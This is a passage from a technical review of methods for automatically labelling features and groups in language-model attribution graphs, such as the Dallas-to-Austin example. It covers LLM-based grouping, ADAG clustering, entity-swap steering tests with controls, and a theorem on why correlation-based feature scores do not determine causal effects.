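3. It reviews the whole result, merges equivalent groups, moves misplaced features and drops groups that have nothing to do with the prompt.

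The instructions include a version of Birardi's Say-X rule in words. If a feature is active on structural words and the same content word consistently follows them, the model should label it "say X". If the feature is active on the content word itself, the model should label it with the concept. When the evidence is unclear, the model should leave out "say". The instructions set no layer limits or numerical thresholds, so the model has to judge what counts as consistent.

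The descriptions give a feature's general meaning, which may not fit the prompt. In the Dallas graph, one feature is described as "capital (economics)" because its top passages are about loans and investment. The third phase puts the unwanted senses of a word in a group like "capital (general)", which separates them from the features for capital cities but doesn't explain what the feature does in a question about Texas. A probe about state capitals would at least show whether the feature responds there too.

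Patel and colleagues used two tests to compare their groups with human annotations of 15 graphs. In *feature detection*, a language model reads a group's description and has to pick the one feature out of ten that belongs to the group. In *text detection*, it has to pick the five texts out of ten that activate features in the group.

| Grouping | Features grouped, on average | Feature detection | Text detection |
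|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotation | 33.7 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Pipeline, 50 most influential features | 26.9 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Pipeline, 100 most influential features | 48.5 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Pipeline, whole graph | 207.5 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | | 10% | 50% |

The pipeline seems to do much better than people at feature detection, but the test favors its method because it checks whether the features in a group have similar descriptions, and the pipeline sorts features by those same descriptions. A person might put the "synergy" feature from the basketball example in a "Michael Jordan" group because of its role in that graph. That choice could be correct and still lower the score. The pipeline and people are practically equal on text detection, which uses the passages themselves. The ranking on feature detection stayed the same when two other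 language models acted as judges, so it doesn't depend on GPT-5 mini judging its own work.

In another test, the pipeline labelled graphs for 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. In 97 of the graphs, it found a group of features for the intermediate step, such as Texas. In two others, it missed features that were present, and the last graph had no such features. Suppressing these groups generally made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

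This is a strong result, though on an easy kind of question. GPT-5 mini's prompt includes the question, and the model can presumably link Dallas to Texas, so it could produce a Texas group without using the descriptions. It is instructed to take names only from the descriptions, and the effects of suppression are evidence that most of the groups are real. A stricter check would pair the Dallas question with features from a graph about another state. If the model still reported a Texas group, the name would be coming from the question.

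Labelling a graph with 40 to 80 features costs about 5 cents, and one with about 585 features costs about 60 cents. These low costs let Patel and colleagues label graphs for 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia and have a language model pick out ten for people to read. Two of the ten were interesting. In one, the sentence said that a highway "begins to follow the North", and the model being studied predicted "Fork". The graph contained groups about rivers, although the text hadn't mentioned water. When the model continued, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River".

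The labels were much less useful for arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers along two paths, one for the last digit and one for the approximate size of the sum. On about 200 addition problems, the pipeline produced 1,885 groups, but only 12 of their names described any arithmetic mechanism. About 65% named symbols in the problem, such as "plus sign", and 29% named numbers that the model might output. Some names were phrases such as "year digits", apparently because digits in ordinary text often appear in dates.

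On 20 of these arithmetic graphs, the groups still scored 87% on feature detection. So a grouping can score well on this measure while explaining almost nothing about the computation. The descriptions cover what kind of text a feature responds to, and the pipeline doesn't use the layers, the token positions or the graph edges that show how features affect one another.

### Grouping features by causes and effects

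In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) group the parts of a graph by what activates them and how they affect the output. They apply this to individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, but the method would also work with features from a dictionary.

For each neuron and prompt, ADAG calculates an *attribution profile* with two lists. The first gives the contribution of each input token to the neuron's activation, and the second gives the neuron's contribution to each of the likeliest output tokens:

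contribution of input token i = x(i) · ∂a/∂x(i)

contribution to output token j = a × ∂y(j)/∂a

Here a is the neuron's activation, x(i) is the list of numbers that represents token i, and y(j) is the logit of output token j. The derivatives measure how much one quantity changes when another changes slightly. ADAG freezes the non-linear parts of the model at their values for that prompt, as in the attribution graphs described earlier.

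These lists can include effects over long distances. Corpus labels are usually based on the assumption that a feature's meaning is visible in the words near the token where it is active and in the next token it promotes. Arora and colleagues found that this works poorly for many neurons. After the first three layers, the eight preceding tokens explained less and less of a neuron's activation. In the first layer, the neuron that contributed most to a predicted token was at an earlier position more than half the time. Birardi's Say-X rule also covers only targets within a few tokens of the peak, so it would miss such delayed effects.

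ADAG then compares every pair of neurons. It calculates one similarity for their inputs and another for their outputs, each from −1 for opposite profiles to 1 for matching ones. It replaces negative values with 0 and takes the harmonic mean:

similarity = 2 × input similarity × output similarity / (input similarity + output similarity)

Suppose "Dallas" activates two neurons, one that promotes "Austin" and one that suppresses it. Their input similarity might be 0.9 and their output similarity −0.8, so their combined similarity is 0 and they are not linked for this prompt. If the output similarity were 0.6, the combined similarity would be 0.72. Birardi's rules can't make this distinction because they use only activations, and both neurons could be active on the same words.

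For each pair of neurons, ADAG averages the similarities over all the prompts in which both appear in the graph. A standard clustering algorithm then groups similar neurons together. A researcher must choose the number of groups by hand, such as 64 for questions about state capitals. With 16 groups, 0.1% of neuron pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14.4% for *k*-means, a common clustering method, on the same profiles.

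After the grouping, one language model reads a group's average profile and proposes descriptions. A second model reads each description without the profile and predicts the contributions. ADAG keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the true values, and a third model shortens the results to a label of a few words.

Arora and colleagues tested this on eight groups that people had made for the Dallas question. They compared the model's descriptions with those of one expert who saw the same examples:

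| Description | Expert's average correlation | Language model's average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Which input tokens activate the group | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Which output tokens it promotes or suppresses | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The model appears to match the expert on inputs and do clearly better on outputs, but the comparison overstates its advantage because its score is the best of 20 attempts, selected by the same correlation. For the "say Austin" group, it did worse than the expert on inputs (0.437 against 0.665) and equally well on outputs.

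With the full set of capital questions, ADAG recovered groups such as "Dallas Texas" and "capital city first token" without human help. Switching off the "Dallas Texas" group reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%. ADAG also found groups that suppress answers, and it labels these groups with "not". Switching off "not[southern capitals]" raised the probability of "Austin" slightly, to 98.4%, which is consistent with its label.

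The short labels can hide poor descriptions. The input description behind the label "North Carolina" begins with the meaningless string "mustacheardownloader". The same group of neurons appears as "Los Angeles California" in one table and "state tokens" in another.

Some labels suggest the opposite of a group's effect. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt that led the model to give dangerous advice about unidentified pills in 28% of its answers. Doubling the activations of a group labelled "safety refusal trigger" raised that share to 66%, although the label suggests it should have fallen. Other labels matched the effects better. Switching off the group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the share to 88%, although many more of the answers also became incoherent.

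ADAG did find some of the arithmetic structure that the corpus descriptions missed. Arora and colleagues ran it on 10,000 additions of two-digit numbers and divided the neurons into 256 groups. For 18 + 24, one group had the label "sums near 42" and was active when the sum was around 40 or 140. Another was active when the sum was even. The problems vary both numbers systematically, so they work much like a large set of probe prompts and reveal patterns that would be invisible in ordinary text.

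Many of the other arithmetic labels are vague, such as "correct diverse addition". No single group was essential to the answer, since the model still preferred 42 when the researchers switched off or doubled any one group.

### Language models and fixed rules compared

These methods differ from Birardi's rules mainly in the evidence they use.

| Method | What it can detect that the rules miss | What the rules use that it doesn't |
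|---|---|---|
| SAGE and DAFI | Responses to texts written to test a particular label; in DAFI, also near misses and promoted words | The same probes for every feature |
| Patel and colleagues | Synonyms, different senses of a word, names of several tokens | Activations on texts about the seed prompt's concepts |
| Arora and colleagues | Whether a group promotes or suppresses an output, including at a distance | The token on which each feature peaks |

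A language model could easily solve some of the naming problems in Birardi's pipeline. It could call a feature "say New York" instead of "Say (New)", and it wouldn't need a separate list of grammatical words to handle French. It could also leave a feature unnamed if the feature peaks on three unrelated words.

But a language model can't make up for missing evidence. Neuronpedia called one feature "AssemblyCulture", and Patel and colleagues' pipeline would probably leave it out of the Dallas graph because of that description. Even simple rules could link the feature to Texas from its responses to Birardi's probes, so the choice of texts mattered more here than the sophistication of the labeller.

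The rules also apply the same standard to every feature. A response that misses a threshold changes the label, even when the question makes the expected answer obvious. Unlike a numerical threshold, GLM-5.2 could treat an activation of 70.25 as negligible. But Birardi's rules have no condition for controls, so they would not have caught that error either.

Token use limits where the agents are practical. DAFI used about 760,000 tokens per feature, so labelling the 1,182 features in Birardi's Dallas graph would take roughly 900 million. The pipeline that Patel and colleagues built uses about 940,000 tokens for an entire graph of 585 features. Birardi's pipeline needs a language model only to write the probes. It would make sense to label the whole graph with a method that uses fewer tokens and run the agents only on the few features on which an explanation depends.

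It isn't yet clear which approach gives the best labels. Neither Patel and colleagues nor Arora and colleagues compared their groups with Birardi's on the same graphs, and the methods have used different models and different kinds of features. A fair comparison would have to give the rules and a language model the same table of probe responses. That would show whether the language model makes better use of the evidence or has mainly benefited from different evidence.

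## Testing labels by changing the features

Researchers can test the labels with an *entity swap*, in which they suppress the features labelled for one entity, amplify those labelled for another, and check whether the model's answer changes to match the second entity.

Lindsey and colleagues did this by hand with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They made a second attribution graph from a prompt about the capital of the state containing Oakland, and took the California features from it. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Some swaps to places other than US states needed stronger activation, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into the steps the model uses for states. The researchers chose the labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they couldn't adjust a group to make its swap work.

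Birardi and Paulo (2026) ran the same kind of test on the groups that the fixed rules produce. The current version of the pipeline paper, *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, reports 44,596 runs, while the conference abstract, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, reports 45,596.

### How a swap works

Each prompt in these tests involves three *fields*. In "The capital of the state containing Fort Wayne is", the input is Fort Wayne, the intermediate step is Indiana and the answer is Indianapolis. To swap Indiana for Minnesota, Birardi and Paulo choose one or more fields, suppress Indiana's features for those fields and amplify Minnesota's. At each layer that the features write to, they add

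change = Σ M × a × d

where the sum runs over the chosen features, a is a feature's original activation and d is its output direction for that layer. The multiplier M is −2 for the features to suppress and 20 for those to amplify. Since the model's own contribution from a suppressed feature is still there, adding −2 times that contribution leaves roughly −1 times the original. The feature's effect is therefore reversed, which goes further than switching it off.

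This method adds a cross-layer feature's output at several layers in one run. Later layers also react to the earlier additions, so the method can count part of a feature's effect twice. This may be one reason multipliers well below 20 often work better.

The attention weights can change during the swap, whereas the attribution graph holds them fixed. This makes a successful swap more informative, because freezing attention would guarantee some of the direct effects that the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues kept attention frozen and held features at their changed values up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer had to match the graph. They therefore gave the most weight to the model's output.

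In the swap from Indiana to Minnesota, Birardi and Paulo changed the features for the state and the capital but not those for the city. The model's answer changed from "Indianapolis" to "St", the beginning of "St. Paul". An appendix lists 200 suppressed and 82 amplified features for this pair, but not which fields they cover.

The model generates ten tokens after each change. A swap is a *hit* if the new answer appears in them, according to a text-matching rule described below. Birardi and Paulo also calculate a *logit margin*, which they call vsMax:

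margin = maximum over t ≤ 10 of [ℓ(target, t) − highest ℓ(other answer, t)]

Here ℓ is the logit of an answer's first token at position t in the continuation. Suppose the target has a logit of 14 and its strongest rival has 16 at the first position, and they have 15 and 12 at the second. The margin is 3 if the target doesn't lead by more at any other position.

The margin compares the target only with the other answers in the same dataset, such as the other state capitals. A positive margin means the target scored higher than those answers at some position, but the model may still have written something else. In a swap from Utah to Iowa, the margin was 14.0, yet the continuation didn't mention Des Moines.

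When a swap fails at the default strength of 20, Birardi and Paulo try seven strengths from 0.1 to 20 and stop at the first hit. If none works, they try six more in the interval where the model's output changes most steeply. The successful strengths cluster around 2.4 and 6.9. Strengths of 50, 100 and 200 produced no new hits on 80 pairs that had come close.

### Labelled features against two controls

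The tests cover four subject areas. They swap each entity with every other in both directions, so 50 states give 50 × 49 = 2,450 pairs.

| Domain | What the prompt asks for | Pairs | Labelled features | Random features | Influence-matched features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | Author of the book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
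| Products | Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | First name of the painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

As a control, Birardi and Paulo change randomly chosen features instead of the labelled ones, with the same number in each layer. They exclude features from any group that matches a concept in the domain, and draw three random sets for each pair. If changing that many features at those depths were enough to produce the target answer, the random sets would produce it too.

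However, random features may influence the output much less than the labelled ones, so the second control matches total influence instead of the number of features. For each side of the swap, Birardi and Paulo add up the influence of the labelled features, then take features from the top of the influence ranking until their total is at least as high. In an invented example, if the labelled features add up to 0.06 and the top three features have influences of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.015, the control uses those three. This control typically uses far fewer features than the labelled set.

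Labelled features do better than both controls in every domain. Among the state pairs, 1,686 were hits only with the labelled features and 5 only with the influence-matched ones. The hits are also specific to the target. From the same starting prompt, Texas features have to produce "Austin" to count as a hit, and Minnesota features "St. Paul". An intervention that always produced the same capital would be right for only about 2% of the pairs.

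The evidence is weakest for Paintings, where the influence-matched test covers only 56 of the 90 pairs. Labelled features had nine hits and the control had four, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### How much comes from choosing the fields

The rates for labelled features count a pair as a hit if any of seven field combinations works. Three of these use one field, three use two, and one uses all three. The hit rates are much lower without this choice:

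| Domain | All fields, strength 20 | All fields, with strength search | Best single combination, strength 20 | Best of seven for each pair, strength 20 | Best of seven, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 31.4% | 43.1% | 43.6% | 69.8% | 72.8% |
| Books | 6.7% | 15.6% | 66.7% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| Products | 23.5% | 25.8% | 34.1% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| Paintings | 4.4% | 11.1% | 6.7% | 13.3% | 18.9% |

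The middle column uses one combination for the whole domain, such as the state and the capital for US states. This is closer to what a researcher could predict in advance, although Birardi and Paulo chose the best combination using the same swaps. For Books, the best single combination achieves most of the headline rate. For US states, it reaches only 43.6%, and choosing a combination separately for each pair adds 26 points before any search.

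The random control has three tries per pair, one for each random set, and also includes the strength search. With seven independent tries instead of three, its rate would rise from 7.6% to about 17% for Products and from 0.7% to under 2% for US states. The labelled features' rates would still be much higher, so extra tries can't explain the whole difference.

The influence-matched control has a strength search but only one set of features per pair, with no choice of fields. The second column of figures gives a fairer comparison, because there the labelled features are also limited to one set. Their rate falls to 43.1% for US states and 25.8% for Products, still far above the control's 4.2% and 1.1%. For Books, the advantage shrinks to 15.6% against 4.4%, or 14 pairs against 4.

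Birardi and Paulo found that the best combination depends largely on the target state, and that the same one often works for many sources. They could get a better estimate from their existing data by choosing a combination for each target using half of the source states, then measuring hits on the other half. This rate would include the benefit of knowing which fields to use, without counting lucky choices for individual pairs.

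### A lenient rule and conflicting figures

The text-matching rule counts a hit if the continuation passes any of three checks:

- It contains the full target answer, ignoring differences such as "St. Paul" and "Saint Paul".
- Its first token is part of the target answer.
- It contains any content word of the target answer that has at least three letters, such as "Harper" for Nelle Harper Lee.

A short blacklist excludes words that would match too easily, such as "city" for the state capitals. But the second check, as described, has no minimum length, so a continuation that began with "in" would count as a hit for both Austin and Lincoln. Under the third check, "Oklahoma" would count as Oklahoma City unless it is also on the blacklist.

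Birardi and Paulo chose this rule after reading outputs that a stricter rule had scored as misses and finding that most were correct. Reading misses can't reveal wrong answers that a rule accepts, so they would also need to check a sample of hits.

The paper applies the same rule to the controls, which helps, but the rule may still favour the labelled features. Amplifying features for Oklahoma is more likely to produce the word "Oklahoma" than amplifying random features, whether or not the model goes on to name the capital. The paper also gives two other definitions of a hit. In the main results table, the target's first token must appear somewhere in the continuation, and in the chart of state swaps, it must be the model's top prediction. The paper reports the same rate, 72.8%, with each of the three definitions.

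Some of the figures are also inconsistent. For US states, one table gives random features a hit rate of 4.6% per run, and 0.7% when Birardi and Paulo take the best of three sets and search for a strength. The second rate shouldn't be lower, because the best of several tries can't be worse than the average try. The 0.7% corresponds to 17 pairs, which could contain at most 51 successful runs at the default strength, whereas 4.6% of 7,350 runs is about 338. Another table gives 0.20% before the search, which fits the lower figure. The 4.6% may come from a different hit rule or be an error. Even if it were correct, seven independent tries at that rate would give a hit rate of only about 28%, against 72.8% for labelled features.

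For Products, the labelled hit rate is 41.7% in the main table but 50.0% in the comparison with influence-matched features. Both tables give 132 pairs, but the second table's figures fit 90 pairs much better, with 45 hits for labelled features, one for the control, and 44 pairs on which only the labelled features succeeded. The comparison therefore seems to have left out 42 pairs. The labelled features still do better, but the 41.7% and 1.1% in the main table probably describe different sets of pairs.

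### Automatic and human labels for Dallas

The Dallas graph is the only one in the study with a published human annotation. To compare the pipeline's labels with the human ones, Birardi and Paulo started from each of the other 49 states and tried to change the answer to "Austin". They amplified the features in either the pipeline's Dallas groups or the human groups. As further controls, they amplified the most influential features without labels, and the human-selected features with their labels shuffled.

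| Features amplified | Source states with a hit, of 49 | Average number amplified per run | Median successful strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline's groups | 40 | 96.5 | 4.1 |
| Human groups | 38 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 most influential | 6 | 100 | 2.4 |
| Human groups with shuffled labels | 0 | 3.4 | None |

A difference of two states is too small to show that either set of labels is better. The two sets also succeed on slightly different states. Only the human groups worked for Missouri and North Dakota, and only the pipeline's groups worked for Colorado.

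The human groups achieved this with 1/24 as many features, so most of the features that the pipeline amplifies are probably unnecessary for the swap. With almost 100 features in each run, a few correctly labelled ones could produce "Austin" even if many of the others were mislabelled. A successful swap is therefore evidence for the group as a whole, not for each feature in it. Removing features one at a time, or amplifying random halves of the group, would show which ones matter.

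Only the features to amplify differ between the rows. The features to suppress always come from the pipeline, because nobody has annotated the other 49 graphs by hand. The comparison therefore doesn't test whether human labels would also work as well for suppression. Birardi and Paulo report an average of 1,253 features to suppress per state, far more than the 40 to 200 in ten other state swaps they list.

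The shuffled labels help rule out luck from repeated tries, since they were tested with the same seven field combinations and the same strength search as the human labels. They never worked, but their interventions were also weaker, with less than a third of the total influence per run. A shuffle that kept the total influence the same would be a better test.

An earlier version of the influence control shows what the labels contribute. In it, Birardi and Paulo gave the most influential features the pipeline's labels and used the seven field combinations to select among them. Changing the top 21, 100 and 200 features succeeded for 63%, 69% and 82% of the source states, respectively. Without labels or a choice of fields, the rates were 6%, 12% and 2%.

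Birardi and Paulo use the second set of figures, because a control for influence shouldn't use the labels it is being compared with. That is reasonable, but the first set is also informative, because the top 200 features with labels did as well as the pipeline's full groups, at 82%. So the labels seem useful mainly for sorting features into city, state and capital, which lets the experimenter leave some of them out. There is little sign that the pipeline picks better features than an influence ranking would, and about 90% of the 21 most influential features are in its groups anyway.

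### Removing an answer is easier than replacing it

Random features rarely produce the new answer, but they usually remove the old one. These rates are for all three fields at a strength of 20:

| Domain | Old answer disappears with labelled features | Old answer disappears with random features |
|---|---|---|
| US states | 92.8% | 83.4% |
| Books | 64.4% | 88.1% |
| Products | 64.4% | 87.4% |
| Paintings | 37.8% | 74.4% |

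In three of the four domains, random features remove the old answer more often than labelled ones. So if suppressing a group labelled "Texas" removes the answer "Austin", that is weak evidence for the label. A model gives the right answer only if many steps work together, and a large enough disturbance to any of them can prevent it. A change produces a particular new answer only if it raises that answer above all the others.

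Birardi and Paulo explain the result partly by arguing that a large enough set of suppressed features will include the ones that the old answer depends on. But the random features come from outside the groups that match a concept, so they should mostly exclude the ones that the answer depends on. The amplification half of the intervention is a more likely cause, because adding 20 times the normal output of dozens of unrelated features would probably disrupt almost any answer.

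The damage from disturbing a model's activity depends on the direction of the disturbance as well as its size. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that researchers usually test a label by changing one feature at one strength, which is only one cell of a larger grid that also includes changing several features together and changing random directions, each at a range of strengths. When they suppressed three features together, the model produced placeholder text even on unrelated tasks. Suppressing any one of the three at the same strength left those tasks intact. In all three models they tested, random directions did less damage than features that disturbed the model's activity by the same amount.

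A check on unrelated prompts would be a useful addition to the entity swap. If amplifying the Minnesota features changed the answer to a question about Indiana but also ruined a cooking recipe, the changed answer would be weaker evidence for the label.

Even the successful swaps often don't raise the new answer's logit. Birardi and Paulo call a redirection clean if, at the first generated token, the new answer's logit rises, the old answer's falls, and the new answer's ends up higher. With the best field combination, this happened in 34.9% of state pairs, and 80% of those were hits. Clean redirections account for only about four in ten of the hits. In many other pairs both logits fell, and the new answer won partly because the old answer's logit fell further.

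Suppressing a feature is more informative when its label predicts what the model will say instead. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports such tests on six hand-labelled groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named state capitals, but for other states. The label predicts this result, and general damage to the model would be unlikely to cause it. Changing the group labelled "state" didn't alter the top prediction at any strength the researchers selected.

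Suppressing a single labelled group often has little effect on the model's answer. Arora and colleagues suppressed each of ADAG's automatically formed groups on the Dallas question. Without the group labelled "capital city first token", the model answered "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%, which suggests that the group helps turn the state into its capital. But the probability of "Austin" stayed at about 96% when they suppressed either the group labelled "western state capitals" or the one labelled "Huntington state names". A small effect doesn't prove a label wrong, because the group can respond to a concept that isn't needed to answer this question, or other groups can produce the same effect.

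Amplifying features can test their label without removing anything. When Patel and colleagues doubled the activations of their groups for the intermediate state or country, the probability of the correct capital rose, even on questions that the model had got wrong. A result obtained at twice the normal activation is easier to relate to the model's ordinary behaviour than one that requires a strength of 20.

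### Why leaving out the input helps

For Books, changing the features for the book and the author gives a hit rate of 66.7%. Also changing the features for the character, the only name in the prompt, reduces the rate to 5.6% in the table of field combinations. For US states, the rate falls from 43.6% to 31.5% when the city's features are changed along with those for the state and the capital. For Products, it falls from 34.1% to 23.5% when the product's features are also changed.

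Birardi and Paulo's explanation is that input features represent what the model has read, while the other two fields represent what it should produce. Amplifying the features for Tulsa can make the model more likely to write "Tulsa". In one group of swaps to Oklahoma, the model wrote "Oklahoma, is Tulsa", naming the city from the target's prompt instead of the capital.

Adding a field also makes the intervention larger, which could do harm whatever the features represent. Searching over strengths helps to separate the effect of size from the effect of the features' content. For US states, using all the fields with a searched strength gives 43.1%, almost the same as leaving out the city at a strength of 20, so leaving out the city may help mostly by making the intervention smaller. For Books, the search raises the rate only to 15.6%, far below the 66.7% without the character, so the content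 of the input features seems to matter more there.

The paper also gives differing figures for the size of this benefit. Birardi and Paulo put it at 14 to 33 percentage points in their discussion, but their tables show about 12 points for US states, 61 for Books and 11 for Products. For Paintings, the rate falls by about 2 points.

Changing the features for one field at a time tests the labels more directly. If amplifying the features that promote "St. Paul" makes the model output "St. Paul", that supports the label "Say (St. Paul)", but it doesn't show that the model uses the state to find the capital. If amplifying only the Minnesota features produces "St. Paul", the model has to get from the state to its capital itself.

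| Domain | Input only | Intermediate step only | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 8.3% | 24.1% | 19.8% |
| Books | 8.9% | 63.3% | 10.0% |
| Products | 0.8% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| Paintings | 3.3% | 1.1% | 6.7% |

The result for Books is particularly strong, since changing only the book's features leads to the right author in almost two thirds of the swaps. The state features succeed in about a quarter and the company features in fewer than one in ten, so the high rates for combined fields don't support each label equally. Averaging these four domains gives 5.3% for inputs, 24.4% for intermediate steps and 13.3% for answers. Birardi and Paulo report averages of 4.8%, 28.5% and 24.7%, which don't follow from the individual results.

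### What failed swaps reveal about labels

Some swaps fail because the intervention is too strong. When Ohio was swapped for Oklahoma at a strength of 20, the output began with "AddTagHelper", a fragment of program code, and did not recover. The same swap succeeded at a strength of 5. Of 42 failed swaps to Oklahoma that had a high logit margin, 37 succeeded at the lower strength. In these cases, the labels were good enough for the test, but the default strength was too high.

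Other failures suggest a problem with the labels. In a swap from Vermont to Kansas, the model wrote "Kansas is Hutchinson", which names a city in Kansas but not its capital, Topeka. Birardi and Paulo tried several strengths without success, and they conclude that the features in the Kansas group represent Kansas cities in general. They also use this pair to illustrate a different problem, in which the target's advantage collapses at lower strengths, so their explanation is uncertain. Separate probes about Hutchinson and Topeka could show whether the features distinguish between the two cities.

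In a swap from Windows to Oculus, Birardi and Paulo changed only the features for the company. They expected the model to name the founder, Palmer Luckey. The new features clearly affected the output, and the old answer disappeared, but the most likely first token was "Rift", at about 55%, and the continuation described a product. "Oculus" was the name of both the company and its headset, so a feature group labelled "Oculus" could represent either one. The swap revealed this ambiguity in the one-word label.

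A swap can also fail because the model can't reliably produce the right answer for the target. Swaps to Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont and Alaska rarely work, and these states' capitals often aren't the model's top prediction even without intervention. When Birardi and Paulo tried to change Kansas to New Hampshire, the model output Oklahoma City. If it can't reliably complete New Hampshire's own prompt with "Concord", the failed swap is weak evidence against the New Hampshire label. Reporting a separate hit rate for targets whose own prompts the model completes correctly would help distinguish these failures from those caused by bad labels.

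Paintings combine several of these problems. The answers are ambiguous first names, and the painter's full name contains the first name, so the groups for the intermediate step and the answer overlap. Error nodes make up 17% of these graphs, more than in any other domain, so the groups may lack features that the swap needs.

When Birardi and Paulo changed the painter and the first name together, 89 of the 90 swaps failed. The exception was a swap from *La Grande Jatte*, by Georges Seurat, to *Water Lilies*, by Claude Monet. "Claude" was already the third-ranked answer before the intervention and reached a probability of only about 6% afterwards. "Georges" remained the dominant name in the continuation.

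## What response patterns can and cannot establish

The label "Texas" on a feature can mean different things. Readers of an attribution graph mostly want to know whether the feature causes the model to use the concept of Texas, but a table of probe responses directly shows only how the feature responded to a few texts.

| Possible meaning of the label | Evidence needed | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
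| The feature responded to Texas in the probes | Activations on the probes and on texts about other things | The Texas probes share something else, such as a sentence form |
| It will respond to new texts about Texas | Activations on texts that played no part in choosing the label, including near misses | It responds only to typical texts, such as those that name Dallas |
| It makes the model act on Texas | The change in output when someone changes the feature, with controls | The feature detects Texas, but the rest of the model hardly uses it |

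Birardi's pipeline doesn't distinguish between these meanings. The label "Say (Austin)" describes a feature's effect on the output, but the pipeline bases it only on the tokens where the feature is active. The DAFI results suggest that what activates a feature is often a poor guide to what it promotes.

Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a feature's being active during a behaviour as weak evidence that it plays a role in producing it. The evidence is moderate if a targeted change to the feature has the predicted effect. It is stronger if the researchers also rule out reconstruction error and other routes to the same result. To rule out reconstruction error, they can add only the difference between the new and old activations:

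h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

If researchers instead replaced h with the dictionary's whole reconstruction, they would also remove everything the dictionary failed to capture, and couldn't tell which of the two changes affected the output.

### Two models that agree on every prompt

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that activations and outputs on ordinary prompts don't in general determine what happens when someone changes a feature. The result covers any statistic calculated from such data, including correlations, differences of means, AUROC and every field of a CPAS.

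A small example shows why. Suppose a model's activity consists of two numbers, x and y, and y is 0 on every prompt anyone has tried. A feature's activation equals x, and steering the feature by one unit adds 1 to both numbers. (On ordinary prompts, the rest of the activity cancels the feature's contribution to y.) Two models calculate the logit of "Austin" differently:

- Model A: logit = x
- Model B: logit = x − 3y

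| | x | y | Logit in model A | Logit in model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Prompt 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Prompt 2 with steering | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The feature's activation correlates perfectly with the logit in both models. But steering on prompt 2 raises the logit by 1 in model A and lowers it by 2 in model B. Replacing the 3 with another number could give the effect any value, so the three prompts do not determine its size or sign.

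In general, if the average change an experimenter makes to the model's activity isn't a combination of the differences in its activity between prompts, the data are consistent with any first-order effect. The example meets this condition because the prompts differ only in x, but steering also changes y.

Real experiments easily meet this condition, because activity has hundreds or thousands of numbers per token, and n prompts give at most n − 1 independent differences. Five probes, compared at one token each, would give at most four independent differences. Guo and colleagues compared groups of at most eleven prompts that shared a task, an answer and a length. For the typical feature, over 99.9% of the steering change lay outside the differences they had observed.

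The theorem is about what the data can rule out, so it doesn't show that associations are usually misleading. More varied prompts also help, because a single prompt on which y isn't 0 would distinguish model A from model B.

### Why an association gives the wrong effect

A correlation has to become a numerical prediction before anyone can compare it with an effect. Guo and colleagues fit a linear probe, a straight line that relates the model's output to the strength of the feature's direction at the final token. Multiplying the slope of this line by the size of a change gives the change in output that the association implies. They compare it with an estimate from gradients:

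first-order effect = average over prompts of (change · gradient)

The gradient lists how sensitive the output is to a very small change in each number in the activity. The dot means multiplying each change by its sensitivity and adding the results.

The gap between the two estimates splits exactly into three terms. The first comes from curvature, since a line fitted across prompts can have a different slope from the model's output at each prompt. The second comes from omitted variables, which vary with the feature in ordinary text but stay fixed when an experimenter changes only the feature. The third arises when the size of the change varies between prompts. For example, switching a feature off makes a bigger change where the feature is more active, and the output may also be more sensitive there. This term is zero when steering changes the feature by a fixed amount.

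Guo and colleagues give a simple example of each. The last column below adds the result of actually making the change.

| Source of the gap | Values on the prompts | Output | Change | Line predicts | Gradient predicts | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | x is −1 or 1 | x³ | Add 1 to x | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable | x and y are always equal | y | Add 1 to x | 1 | 0 | 0 |
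| Varying size of change | x is 0 or 2 | x²/4 | Set x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the last row, the line is exactly right, but the gradient is off by a factor of two because the gradient at x = 2 describes a small step, and the curve flattens out on the way down to 0.

Omitted variables are a danger in the Dallas graph because features for Texas and features that promote "Austin" tend to be active on the same prompts. A Texas feature could therefore correlate with the answer even if only the "Austin" features contributed to it.

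### A test on four language models

Guo and colleagues ran the comparison on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with a sparse autoencoder at one layer. Eleven tasks covered subjects such as capitals, antonyms and subtraction. The researchers selected features using 7,063 prompts and kept 1,755 others for testing. They switched off one feature at a time and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer.

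| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, association | Average error, gradient | Average error, association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

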